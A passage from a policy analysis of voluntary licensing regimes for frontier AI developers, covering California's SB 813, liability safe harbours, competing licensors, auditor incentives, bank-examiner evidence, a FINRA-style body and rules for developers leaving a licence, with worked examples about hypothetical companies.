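*Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version of SB 813, objected that immunity from liability makes injured people absorb losses for which they are not responsible. In one of its examples, a company buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer, because the bill made an exception only for intentional misconduct. The analysis also warned that businesses using certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers.

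Ball's version would avoid some of this. It protects only developers, and his exception for recklessness might apply to a developer that ignored a known danger. But if a developer was merely careless and an intruder used its model against a hospital, the hospital could sue only the intruder, who may be impossible to find or have no money.

Ball doesn't answer this objection directly. His closest reply is that the tort system compensates people badly. About half of the money awarded reaches victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. The federal programme for vaccine injuries, which pays claims outside the tort system, delivers an estimated 85%. He also intends the private bodies to prevent harm, which a lawsuit can't do for someone already injured.

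This reply is incomplete, because about half the money lost to lawsuits reaches victims, and the safe harbour replaces that half with nothing. The vaccine programme is a good argument for a compensation fund, but Ball doesn't propose one. Calder could afford to pay into such a fund. Its expected loss from lawsuits is $20 million a year, of which victims would receive about $10 million. A fund as efficient as the vaccine programme could deliver the same amount for about $11.8 million. Calder would save $8.2 million, which is much less than its $30 million compliance bill.

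The safe harbour also weakens the incentive to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a new safeguard costs Calder $4 million a year and halves its chance of losing the $2 billion lawsuit. The safeguard saves Calder $10 million a year without a licence and $5 million with the presumption, so Calder buys it in either case. With a full safe harbour, it saves nothing in court, so Calder has no legal reason to buy it unless the licensor insists. The Judiciary Committee's analysis made the same point when it called the bill a ceiling on safety. The protection most likely to attract Calder therefore also gives it the least reason to be careful. Ball's exception for gross negligence restores some of the incentive, but only to avoid the worst lapses.

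Ball has since become more comfortable with leaving AI to the courts. *Be It Enacted*, a later proposal in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, mentions his "change of heart regarding the common law", the judge-made law from which most tort rules come. He now expects the common law to work well for AI for the next few years and perhaps much longer. If he is right, developers will have less to fear from the courts and will accept fewer duties in return for protection.

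### How California's SB 813 lost its protection

Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the private certifiers, sponsored SB 813. Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal. But the bill's first AI version, dated 26 March 2025, went further than his proposal. Its affirmative defence also covered harm unrelated to misuse and had no exception for recklessness.

The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the defence was either unnecessary or harmful. If a certifier set a good standard, a developer could already argue in court that meeting it showed due care. If the standard was bad, injured people shouldn't lose their claims because of it. This is a strong argument about fairness, but it leaves out the certainty a developer would gain from knowing before a trial that it couldn't lose.

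In response to the criticism, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a claimant could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. A presumption that easy to rebut would probably have been worth much less to Calder than the $10 million in the table.

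LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists the bill as held in committee on 23 May 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that a co-founder of Fathom said that October that a refined bill would change the type of legal protection. The version of 5 January 2026 offered no legal protection. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, then complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

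TechNet had also opposed the bill when it offered near-total immunity, as had the California Chamber of Commerce. They objected to vague terms and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. Trade associations don't speak for any particular frontier developer, but their opposition suggests that protection in court may not win over companies that distrust the people who will set the standard.

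The final law's sentence on lawsuits came from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2026. The committee's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists it among several amendments made in response to stakeholders. In August, legislators dropped a planned state commission and gave its remaining work to an existing agency. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September.

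The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require developers to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to do business in California. Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has another year to decide how auditors can qualify.

### What reason is left to join in California

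The sentence on lawsuits gives developers little reason to hire a verifier. As the Consumer Attorneys pointed out, developers could already tell a court that they had followed a good standard. An audit could even hurt a developer, because if it is relevant to the case, the claimant will want to know what the auditor found, and an ignored warning would look very bad. A cautious lawyer might advise against commissioning an audit unless the developer was confident of the result.

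Reputation is a better reason to opt in. The Judiciary Committee's analysis suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough reward. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill in 2026, liked its plan for an advanced safety standard because it would give developers a credible way to show that they did more than the minimum. But the final law contains no advanced standard, so customers may struggle to tell an excellent developer from an adequate one.

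Other states' laws may give developers a more practical reason to opt in. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The California law requires its agency to accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable. A developer that already pays for an Illinois audit might therefore get a Californian one for little extra money. This low cost would satisfy the participation condition, but most of the safety work would be due to Illinois's compulsory law.

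A developer that stopped hiring a Californian verifier would lose some reputation and a modest piece of evidence for future lawsuits. The state could not use the threat of that loss to demand much.

### Relief from state laws

Congress could offer licensed developers relief from the laws of all fifty states, which California can't. The exemption would be worth whatever a developer would otherwise spend on following the state rules it covered. But residents of the states with those rules would lose protections that their own legislatures had passed.

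Preemption could also make leaving very expensive. A developer that gave up its licence after five years would immediately have to comply with every state law the licence had exempted it from, including some it had never built the systems to obey. Losing a safe harbour, by contrast, exposes a former member to a lawsuit that may never be filed.

OpenAI offered a bargain of this kind in March 2025, in its suggestions for the White House's AI Action Plan. Developers would voluntarily work with the federal government, including on testing their models, in return for relief from state AI laws. Developers were willing to do some of this testing without that relief, so the public would have gained less from the bargain than it might seem. By June 2026 they had partnered with a federal centre on pre-release evaluations, according to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework.

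In the blueprint, OpenAI still asks Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety, but it now wants federal evaluation of the most capable models to be mandatory. The government would not be able to block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if the evaluators missed their deadline. The blueprint also rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability. This doesn't rule out a narrow one like Ball's, but it suggests that at least one major developer cares more about preemption than about protection from lawsuits.

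Ball later moved in the same direction, proposing to bar certain state AI laws for three years, including laws on algorithmic pricing and discrimination, while requiring large developers to disclose how they handle safety. Both proposals and the Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would give preemption to every developer and impose duties on all those above some threshold. If any of them became law, an opt-in licence could no longer offer the same relief as a reward for joining.

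Preemption is also worth less to a developer if the states copy one another's laws. OpenAI's blueprint describes the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as sharing requirements, so a developer that follows one already meets much of what the others require. TechNet sees more conflict and points to differing proposals in Ohio and Connecticut.

### Government contracts

The government can also reward developers by buying from them. OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. A legislature could make a licence a condition of federal purchases in the same way. If Calder sells $100 million a year to federal agencies, keeps a fifth of that as profit and would lose all of those sales without a licence, the rule makes a licence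 worth $20 million a year to Calder.

Besides Calder's own sales, the rule could affect companies that build on its model. A software company that uses the model and sells to a defence agency would lose that customer if Calder gave up its licence, so it would either press Calder to keep the licence or switch to a licensed rival.

Nobody injured by AI loses a claim under this arrangement. Taxpayers may pay more if fewer companies can bid, and an agency may have to do without the best model. A developer that leaves loses its government business when its contracts end, or sooner if the contracts allow it. But the rule puts no direct pressure on a developer without government customers. It may not work on the strongest developer either, because an agency that badly wants its model will look for an exception.

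### Early information and antitrust cover

A licensor could show members draft standards early, so they could prepare their tests before rivals do. The government could also share what it knows about threats, including classified intelligence that no company could collect. Members would save time on compliance and could fix some weaknesses before attackers found them.

The government can withhold draft standards from unlicensed developers with little harm, but withholding warnings may put the public at risk. If it learns of a way to extract instructions for a weapon from several companies' models, it should tell the unlicensed companies too, because their users could do just as much damage. The most valuable information is therefore a poor reward for joining. It also gives members little reason to stay, because a developer that leaves still knows what it has already learned.

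Antitrust cover would remove the legal risk in sharing safety information directly with rivals. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for legal certainty on exchanging threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents. An intermediary of the kind Ball proposes can help even without a new law, and he notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already acts as one. The May 2025 version of SB 813 required certifiers to plan how they would limit antitrust risk when collecting data, but gave developers no immunity.

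If shared test methods save Calder $5 million a year, that saving shrinks as other members leave, because fewer companies contribute. This benefit therefore makes a collapse more likely once departures begin. Legal protection for sharing information should apply only to specified safety information, because customers are harmed if companies use safety meetings to agree on prices or limit competition. A developer that leaves should lose this protection for future exchanges but keep it for past ones, since few companies would share anything if they could later lose protection for what they had already shared.

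### Putting a package together

A full safe harbour worth $20 million, government business worth $20 million and shared testing worth $5 million add up to $45 million, the same total as in the original example. That was $5 million less than was needed to keep all five developers under the original standard.

If all five companies valued the inducements as Calder does, a legislature that offered the full safe harbour would need other inducements worth $30 million. If it offered only the presumption, so that injured people kept more of their rights, it would need $40 million worth. Government contracts could provide some of that value, but only for companies that sell to the government. A legislature that can't provide the rest will have to weaken the standard, accept that some developers won't join or make some of the duties compulsory.

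## Choosing who grants licences and whether developers may switch

Suppose Larkfield thinks one of the tests in its licence is a waste of money. Its options depend on who granted the licence.

If one public agency licenses every developer, Larkfield can argue with the agency or give up its licence. If several private licensors compete, it can also switch to one that doesn't require the test. A third option is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government supervisor. Larkfield would then have no other licensor to switch to, but it could vote for board members who oppose the test.

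| Licensor | What Larkfield can do besides complain | What limits strictness |
|---|---|---|
| One public agency | Hand back the licence | What the licence is worth to the least willing developer |
| Several private licensors | Hand back the licence or switch | The minimum that the authorising body enforces |
| Self-regulatory organisation, voluntary membership | Hand back the licence or vote for a weaker rule | What the licence is worth, and the industry's votes |
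| Self-regulatory organisation, compulsory membership | Vote for a weaker rule | The industry's votes, and the supervisor's readiness to overrule them |

Competition between licensors can weaken the standard even if no developer leaves the regime. In the five-developer example, the licence was worth $45 million a year to each company, so a single licensor could set a standard that cost Westmoor $45 million and still keep all five. If there were two private licensors and one set that standard, the other could win Westmoor with a standard that cost it $40 million. If the authorising body would tolerate a standard that cost Westmoor only $25 million, the licensors could keep undercutting each other until they reached that level. All five developers would still have the full safe harbour, but the public would get much less safety in return.

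This assumes that developers choose a licensor on cost alone. A developer that sells to hospitals might pay more for a licensor with a reputation for strictness.

A single public licensor has its own problems. It may lack the technical staff it needs, as Smith warned. A new president could also appoint a director who dislikes the idea of licensing, and all five developers would then have a lax licensor at the same time.

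### Hadfield and Clark's answer to undercutting

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) let developers switch between private regulators but try to stop this from lowering the standard. The government sets the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and private regulators work out how to achieve them. A regulator keeps its government licence only if it delivers those outcomes. In theory, regulators can therefore compete on cost but not by being lax.

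Hadfield and Clark want this competition mainly because it would draw money and talent into inventing better checks. For example, a car regulator might use machine learning on driving data to spot dangerous behaviour before it causes a crash.

The government would need enough expertise to recognise a failing regulator, and the regulator would have to believe that it could lose its licence. This threat is realistic only if the regulator's clients have other regulators to move to. Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government might cap the share of the market one regulator can serve.

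The design works best where failures are common enough to count, as crashes are. AI catastrophes will hopefully be too rare for that. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a lax regulator's have a 2% chance. After five years, the lax regulator would still have a clean record about nine times in ten. The government couldn't tell the two apart by their results, and the lax one would probably be cheaper.

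Hadfield and Clark's own example for frontier AI deals with this by relying on judgement. In it, red-teaming companies attack a model to find its weaknesses, with the aim of making sure that it won't help anybody build a biological weapon. An expert group would license companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model could withstand the best available attacks. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise their view as they watched the companies work. This is sensible, but it means the government judges the tests instead of counting outcomes. If the experts can't tell a thorough red team from a superficial one, a red-teaming company can cut thoroughness more easily than anything else.

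Ball's opt-in version starts with less protection against this. His commission would check that an applicant was technically capable, and lawmakers might set targets once they had more data on harm. Until then, licensors could compete on leniency as well as price. To keep politics out, Ball would also deny the commission broad power to make rules.

Ball also wants several licensors because they could specialise. One might serve start-ups that build agents on other companies' models, and another might serve developers of biological models. But licensors could specialise even if Larkfield couldn't choose between two of them for the same product.

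### Paying auditors to be vigilant

A private auditor also needs an incentive to look hard for problems. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how a government could provide that incentive when it can't tell good auditors from bad.

In the model, each auditor chooses to be careful or lax. A careful auditor loses 1 per client unless the government pays it, while a lax auditor breaks even. In the main scenario, a careful auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and a lax auditor never catches one. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how to develop their systems. An unsafe company works one and a half times as fast as a safe one, so it usually reaches the market first, but it runs a 60% risk of disaster. If an auditor catches it, it must slow down to half the speed of a safe company.

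The government could pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. It could also pay auditors for every client and take the money back if they fail to catch an unsafe one, a scheme Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives. With a payment of 1.2, their formulas give the following earnings per client.

| How companies behave | Careful auditor, bounty | Lax auditor, bounty | Careful auditor, vigilant incentives | Lax auditor, vigilant incentives |
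|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a careful auditor never does better than a lax one. A larger bounty could make careful auditing profitable while companies were unsafe, but the companies would then start acting safely, and the auditor would have nobody to catch. The auditor would then drop the expensive checks, and the companies would become unsafe again.

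Vigilant incentives make careful auditing worthwhile for auditors in the bottom row, where careful auditing changes what companies do. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful auditing, which is 1 in this example. Bova and colleagues then let auditors and companies imitate whoever was doing best and calculated how the market would behave in the long run. No auditors invested in careful auditing with the bounty, but many did with vigilant incentives. More companies also developed safely with vigilant incentives, although some auditors still became complacent from time to time.

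Bova and colleagues also compared this market with a government regulator that caught unsafe companies equally often. The government regulator reduced risk more because it never became lax, but it also slowed companies down when the risk was low enough that society would have preferred speed. Overall, the private auditors did better because they stopped investing where their checks made no difference.

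This advantage shrinks as AI gets more dangerous to outsiders. When the harm to outsiders was large, such as a fifth of society's benefit from getting new AI as soon as possible, Bova and colleagues found that overregulation was no longer an important concern. They take this as a reason to spend more on auditing, but it also removes their main reason for preferring private auditors to a public regulator.

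The bigger problem for an opt-in licence is that companies in the model can't leave the scheme or switch auditors. The government makes every company use an auditor, and the model matches companies with auditors. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model what drives competition between auditors, and they expect companies to pay more to auditors who are likely to judge them favourably. A small premium would be enough to undo their result. In the bottom row of the table, a careful auditor earns only 0.2 more than a lax one, so if companies could choose their auditor and paid an extra 0.3 for a lax one, auditors would earn more by being lax.

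The number of companies matters too. The main results assume 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Cutting the auditors to about 10 changed nothing, but cutting the companies to about 10 weakened the benefits, and a frontier regime might have only five companies. The government also has to find out about unsafe development independently, or it wouldn't know when to take its money back.

In an earlier version of *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) suggest that private regulators could also enforce voluntary safety agreements between companies. But they warn that such agreements don't account for harm to outsiders and so can't replace government targets.

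### Bank examiners with the same rules and different ratings

American banks have long been able to choose their supervisors. A bank can get its charter, or licence to operate, from the federal government or from a state. Both state and federal examiners inspect state-chartered banks. Defenders of the system argue that competition between supervisors makes them trim unnecessary rules, while critics argue that it makes them lax.

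A bank may pick the supervisor that suits what it already planned to do, so comparing banks with different charters won't settle this. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) instead compares how state and federal examiners rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Under a policy that grew out of a 1994 law, the two kinds of examiner take turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and the bank can't choose whose turn it is. The ratings run from 1, the best, to 5, and cover things like a bank's capital, loans and management.

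Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in ratings of management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits under federal examiners.

Leniency seems to have been harmful. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners had more bank failures, and banks that were treated more leniently were more likely to get into serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) were slightly more cautious in the published version, writing that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

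The main cause appears to have been concern for the local economy, since state examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high. They were also more lenient where their departments had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks.

The bank examiners differed in strictness even though they applied identical rules, so an authorising body can't make its licensors equally strict just by giving them the same standard. Deciding whether a red team tried hard enough takes at least as much judgement as rating a bank's management. A state that licensed AI developers might also hesitate to fail a large local employer.

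The rotation doesn't show what happens when a bank switches charters to escape a tough examiner, and the evidence on this is mixed. Some of it supports letting banks switch. Agarwal and colleagues found that charter switches were fairly rare among the banks they studied, and no more likely under one kind of examiner than the other. Banks also have reasons to prefer one charter other than avoiding tough examiners. Small banks like the lower fees and simpler applications of state charters, while large banks that want branches in several states tend to prefer national ones.

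On the other hand, banks' decisions about which states to enter were related to the gap between state and federal examiners there. Agarwal and colleagues also cite studies by the economists Rosen and Rezende as suggesting that banks seek out more lenient supervisors, including by changing charter. Large banks are able to switch. JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a national to a state charter and back during the study period.

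Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, is the usual cautionary example. In March 2007 it left the supervisor of national banks for the Office of Thrift Supervision, and less than a year later, with losses mounting, it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. The new supervisor wasn't responsible for the many bad loans Countrywide had made before the move. But a company that expects trouble has more reason than most to look for a lenient supervisor, so a licensor should be suspicious of a developer that arrives shortly after a bad audit elsewhere.

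The Office of Thrift Supervision also oversaw Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a congressional investigation attributed the failure largely to delayed action caused by inconsistent oversight by that office and the federal deposit insurer.

An authorising body could rotate licensors, assigning one to each developer for, say, two years. Larkfield could still complain about the useless test, but it couldn't threaten to switch licensors, and each licensor would know that a successor would review its work. As with switching, each new licensor would have to start afresh. Rotation also does little to make a lax licensor strict. Agarwal and colleagues found that alternating examinations were significantly more lenient than the earlier arrangement, in which state and federal supervisors both monitored the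 bank continuously. For the most dangerous models, it may be worth paying for two licensors at once.

### Punishing a lax licensor's clients

Ball would let developers choose their licensor but give them a reason to avoid lax ones. If the commission revokes a private licensor's authority, every developer that the licensor certified loses its safe harbour. In his example, Companies A and B both use the most lenient licensor. Company B's model causes a major harm, the commission revokes the licensor's authority, and Company A loses its safe harbour too.

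Suppose that a lax licensor saves each client $10 million a year, and that each client has a 5% chance per year of causing a harm serious enough for the commission to act. Revocation then costs every client $90 million, the value of holding the licence for two years.

| Clients of the lax licensor | Chance of revocation each year | Expected yearly cost to each client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $4.5 million |
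| 2 | 9.8% | $8.8 million |
| 3 | 14.3% | $12.8 million |
| 4 | 18.5% | $16.7 million |

One or two developers would still use the lax licensor, because they save $10 million and risk less than that. A third developer would stay away. The safeguard keeps most developers from using the lax licensor but doesn't get rid of it.

However, these figures assume that the commission always carries out its threat. This is believable when the licensor has two clients, but if it has four of the five developers, revoking its authority would remove legal protection from most of the industry in one day, including three companies that had done nothing wrong. If government contracts depended on the licence, federal agencies would lose four of their five suppliers. The remaining licensor might have only enough staff to audit one developer, and four more would be asking for audits.

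If the developers expect the commission to go through with it only one time in four, the expected cost to each of the four clients drops from $16.7 million to about $4.2 million, well below the $10 million they save. That is also slightly less than the $4.5 million that a lax licensor's only client would face, so developers are now better protected when others use the lax licensor too.

Even if a third developer would stay away from a lenient licensor, a licensor could still get four. The easiest way is to start out strict, attract developers with good staff and reasonable fees, and relax its standards once it is too big to close. The safeguard does not prevent this. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and intends the commission to use it only for serious misconduct, so a licensor that became slightly more lenient every year might never trigger it.

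A cap of two clients per licensor would keep the threat believable. But five developers would then need at least three licensors capable of testing frontier models, and three may not exist. The commission could also use milder penalties. Hadfield and Clark would let the government suspend a private regulator's licence or attach conditions to it, and the commission is more likely to do either than to shut down a licensor with four clients.

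The commission could also distinguish between the clients. After a revocation, a public agency could re-audit each developer within a few months. Developers that passed would keep their safe harbour throughout, and any that failed would lose it immediately. Company A would have little to fear if it had been careful, but a company that had chosen the licensor for its leniency would still have a lot to lose. The government would have to recruit capable auditors of its own, which would undercut one of the main arguments for private licensors.

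### A FINRA for AI

In 2026 several people proposed a single self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, traces the idea from his own proposal in April. Google published a version in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and said he wanted it running by the end of the year. Reports emerged days later that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator, which would answer to the SEC.

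The companies had a practical reason to be interested. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), export controls had just led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI had significantly changed a model before release at the government's request. Both companies objected. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's plan, under which independent technical experts would review models.

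Thomas would make membership compulsory for any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, though he would treat foreign companies and open-weight models, which anybody can download, separately. A dissatisfied member could appeal to the organisation's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court, but it couldn't escape the rules by resigning. Thomas sees rough agreement among the proposals that frontier models would have to meet the organisation's standards before deployment, but he notes that they don't specify who would check or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The Treasury plan may be voluntary. Claims Journal doesn't say whether developers would have to join, but it describes the plan as closer to Trump's voluntary review system than to the export controls.

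Once developers can't leave, they have to influence the rules from inside, so the board's design matters most. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas would likewise have independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. If each of the five developers had a seat, as he would allow at first, there would be seven or eight independent governors.

That majority is less safe than it sounds, because under Thomas's rules a new independent governor would also need the support of most of the industry governors. Three developers could therefore block anybody they expected to be strict. Thomas reasonably wants governors whom the industry respects, but giving the industry a veto to get them has serious drawbacks. The supervisor could also veto candidates, but it couldn't put a strict one on the board.

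His other safeguards are stronger. The supervisor could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the organisation's response was inadequate. It could also enforce the rules directly against members. Funding would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, so no developer could threaten to withhold its fees, as a large client of a private licensor could. Only the board could remove its own members, which would partly protect against a president who wanted a lax licensor.

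Thomas also expects members to want strict enforcement against one another, because each rule burdens some companies more than others. This may be optimistic with only five developers. Larkfield might gain if Westmoor is punished this year, but Westmoor will vote on a rule affecting Larkfield next year, so both may prefer to leave each other alone.

Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding and salaries high enough to attract AI engineers (roughly $1 million a year, by his estimate). He argues that Congress never does this in practice, but has repeatedly created self-regulatory organisations with these advantages.

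The White House chief of staff was reviewing the Treasury plan in July, and Trump hadn't yet seen it. The September accord he later signed is voluntary, whereas Thomas thinks legislation is essential to make a self-regulatory organisation's rules binding. Congress hadn't passed such a law by early December.

In the meantime, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary body with an exemption from antitrust law. The body would write testing guidelines for a federal AI centre to approve, and agencies could then buy only from developers that followed them. Larkfield could vote on these guidelines and also leave the body, and rules tend to be weak when developers can do both. But Thomas expects the early members to set norms that would last once membership became compulsory, so a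 developer that left would lose its vote on rules it might later have to obey.

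## Writing the rules for leaving

Suppose Larkfield has lost the argument over the test it considers useless. No other licensor will offer it easier terms, so it decides to hand back its licence. How much safety the public loses depends on what the legislature wrote into the licence before Larkfield joined.

### Who may leave, and when

The simplest rule lets a developer resign on any day and for any reason. A minimum term of two years would keep the membership stable, but it would deter developers like Calder that are unsure of their future costs from joining. An annual window for resignations would slow a collapse. If Westmoor left in January, Larkfield would have to wait until the next January to follow, and the licensor would have a year to repair the terms. But Larkfield can foresee the wait, so it may resign alongside Westmoor just in case. Letting developers resign at any time with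 a period of notice gives Larkfield less reason to panic, as long as a developer can withdraw its notice.

A harder question is whether a developer may leave while the licensor is investigating it. Allowing this would let Larkfield resign as soon as an auditor finds something, but forbidding it would let a licensor keep an unhappy member for years by never closing the case.

American regulators of brokers have dealt with this problem. *Notice To Members 91-60*, issued in 1991 by FINRA's predecessor, sets out an amendment that appears to delete a reference to examinations in progress from the rule on resigning. The amendment also extended the time limit for complaints against firms that had already resigned, from one year to two. FINRA reported that the SEC approved the longer period in March 1992. A regulator can safely let a firm leave if it can still pursue the firm afterwards, so an AI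 licence should allow Larkfield to leave and the investigation to continue.

### Notice

Suppose a training run takes 120 days and the licence requires another 30 days of testing before release. If developers can leave with 30 days' notice, Larkfield could resign on day 30 of the run, leave on day 60 and finish the model without a licence. The licensor would have supervised the first half of the training and none of the tests.

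| Larkfield gives notice on | Leaves on, with 30 days' notice | Work it can do unlicensed | Leaves on, with 150 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 30 | 90 days of training, all testing | Day 150 |
| Day 30 | Day 60 | 60 days of training, all testing | Day 180 |
| Day 90 | Day 120 | All testing | Day 240 |
| Day 120 | Day 150 | None | Day 270 |

The notice period therefore has to be at least 150 days to cover a run that is already under way, and even that is enough only if the run stays on schedule. If training slipped by 40 days, Larkfield could give notice on day 0 and leave ten days before the model was ready for testing. It could also start a new run during the notice period and finish it after leaving. Five months is also a long time to hold a developer to a rule that may be useless.

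Attaching the duty to the training run is better. Any model that Larkfield starts training while it holds the licence, including during its notice period, would have to pass the licence's tests before release. Thirty days' notice would then be enough. Larkfield could scrap the run and start again after leaving, but doing so on day 60 would waste 60 days of computing.

The clause also has to cover models built from earlier ones, because developers often continue training an existing model. Otherwise Larkfield could stop training on day 60, leave, and resume training the model under a new name. Larkfield should face only the tests that applied on the day it gave notice, or the licensor could keep adding duties for a company that no longer has a say in them.

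During the 30 days, the licensor can also try to change Larkfield's mind. If Larkfield is leaving only because Westmoor is, and the licensor persuades Westmoor to stay, both can withdraw their notices.

### A public explanation

The licensor can't do this without knowing why Larkfield is leaving. Some arms-control treaties require a departing state to explain itself, and a licence could require the same of a developer. But a statement written for the public will probably consist of general complaints about red tape. Larkfield would be franker in a confidential statement, because it could discuss its costs without informing its rivals, but then its customers wouldn't learn why it left.

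The licence could require two statements from a departing developer, one public and one confidential. In the public statement, Larkfield would list the duties it intends to stop performing and when. Anyone could later check the list against what Larkfield did, and a hospital buying from Larkfield would know which duties it no longer performs. In the confidential statement, Larkfield would tell the licensor which duties cost too much and whether it would have stayed if all its rivals had.

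### Tail obligations

Under FINRA's *Retention of Jurisdiction* rule for firms, FINRA has two years after a member's resignation takes effect to file a complaint about conduct that began before that date. If an AI licence copied this rule and Larkfield had faked a safety test in its last month as a member, the licensor could still bring a case during those two years.

Under its *Retention of Jurisdiction* rule for individuals, FINRA can also bring a complaint against someone who leaves and then fails to provide information it requests. The rule for firms has no such wording. An AI licence should require companies to provide requested information even after they leave, because most of the evidence about how Larkfield trained a model is on Larkfield's own computers.

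These rules let FINRA punish a former member for what it did, but they don't make the firm keep following FINRA's other rules. That matters less for brokers, who generally can't deal with the public without belonging to FINRA. But Larkfield will still have millions of people using its models the day after it leaves. Its tail obligations should therefore include keeping its training records, reporting serious incidents, and fixing dangerous weaknesses in models it released under the licence.

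Two years may be too short for a model that causes harm in its third year. The period could instead start when the licensor discovers the misconduct, with an outer limit of perhaps five years. But a longer period makes joining riskier, so it makes sense to keep two years for ordinary breaches and allow five for deliberate deception, since honest developers have little reason to fear the longer limit.

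A licensor also needs some way to enforce these duties once a developer leaves, since it can no longer threaten to withdraw the licence. It could require every member to post a bond, to be returned at the end of the tail if the member has done what it promised. If Larkfield would save $10 million by skipping the tests on its last licensed model, and the licensor would catch it half the time, the bond would have to be larger than $20 million to deter this. A bond costs a developer that leaves honestly only the use of the money in the meantime, whereas an exit fee would not be returned.

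That cost can still deter developers from joining. At 8% a year, tying up $20 million costs $1.6 million a year. Westmoor only broke even when the benefit was raised to $50 million, so a bond of this size would keep it out. The other four would then follow one by one, as before.

The legislature could raise the benefit by $1.6 million to pay for the bond. It would be cheaper to let a former member keep something it values for as long as it performs its tail obligations. The best candidate is legal protection for its older models.

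### Whether protection survives for older models

Most of the licence's benefits can stop when a developer leaves. The safe harbour is harder to end, because people will keep using and misusing models that the developer released while it held the licence.

A developer that leaves should stay protected from liability for injuries that happened before it left, since it was meeting its obligations at the time. For later injuries, a legislature could end protection on the day the developer leaves, as the early versions of SB 813 would have done. It could instead keep the protection for licensed models permanently. Or it could keep it for two years, if the developer maintains those models.

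Calder's full safe harbour was worth $20 million a year, or $40 million over two years. Suppose its older models account for three-quarters of its legal risk in the first year after it leaves, a quarter in the second and none after that. Protecting only those models is then worth $15 million in the first year and $5 million in the second. Suppose also that maintaining them properly costs $4 million in total.

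| Protection for models released under the licence | What Calder loses by leaving, over two years |
|---|---|
| Ends when Calder leaves | $40 million |
| Lasts permanently, with no conditions | $20 million |
| Lasts two years if Calder maintains the models | $24 million |

Ending all protection gives Calder by far the strongest reason to stay. It also lets people sue again if an older model injures them. But it gives the licensor too much power. Calder can't undo a release, so once its models are in use, the licensor could add one expensive duty after another, knowing that Calder would lose $40 million by refusing. Calder will consider this before it joins. If it sees an even chance that it will later want to leave, ending all protection makes joining worth $10 million less to it than permanent protection would, while the conditional rule makes joining worth only $2 million less.

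Permanent protection is lenient on developers but makes leaving too easy. Calder could release its best model under the licence, resign the next day and stop watching for misuse, and the hospital still couldn't sue Calder.

The conditional rule is the best of the three. The protection was meant to secure both testing before release and care afterward. Calder has already done the testing, and it should keep its protection only while it provides the care. This rule also solves most of the enforcement problem without requiring a bond, because Calder would lose protection worth up to $20 million if it neglected its older models. For up to two years, though, injured people still can't sue a company that has left. A legislature that finds this unacceptable could shorten the period, but it should expect to have to lighten the duties or accept fewer members.

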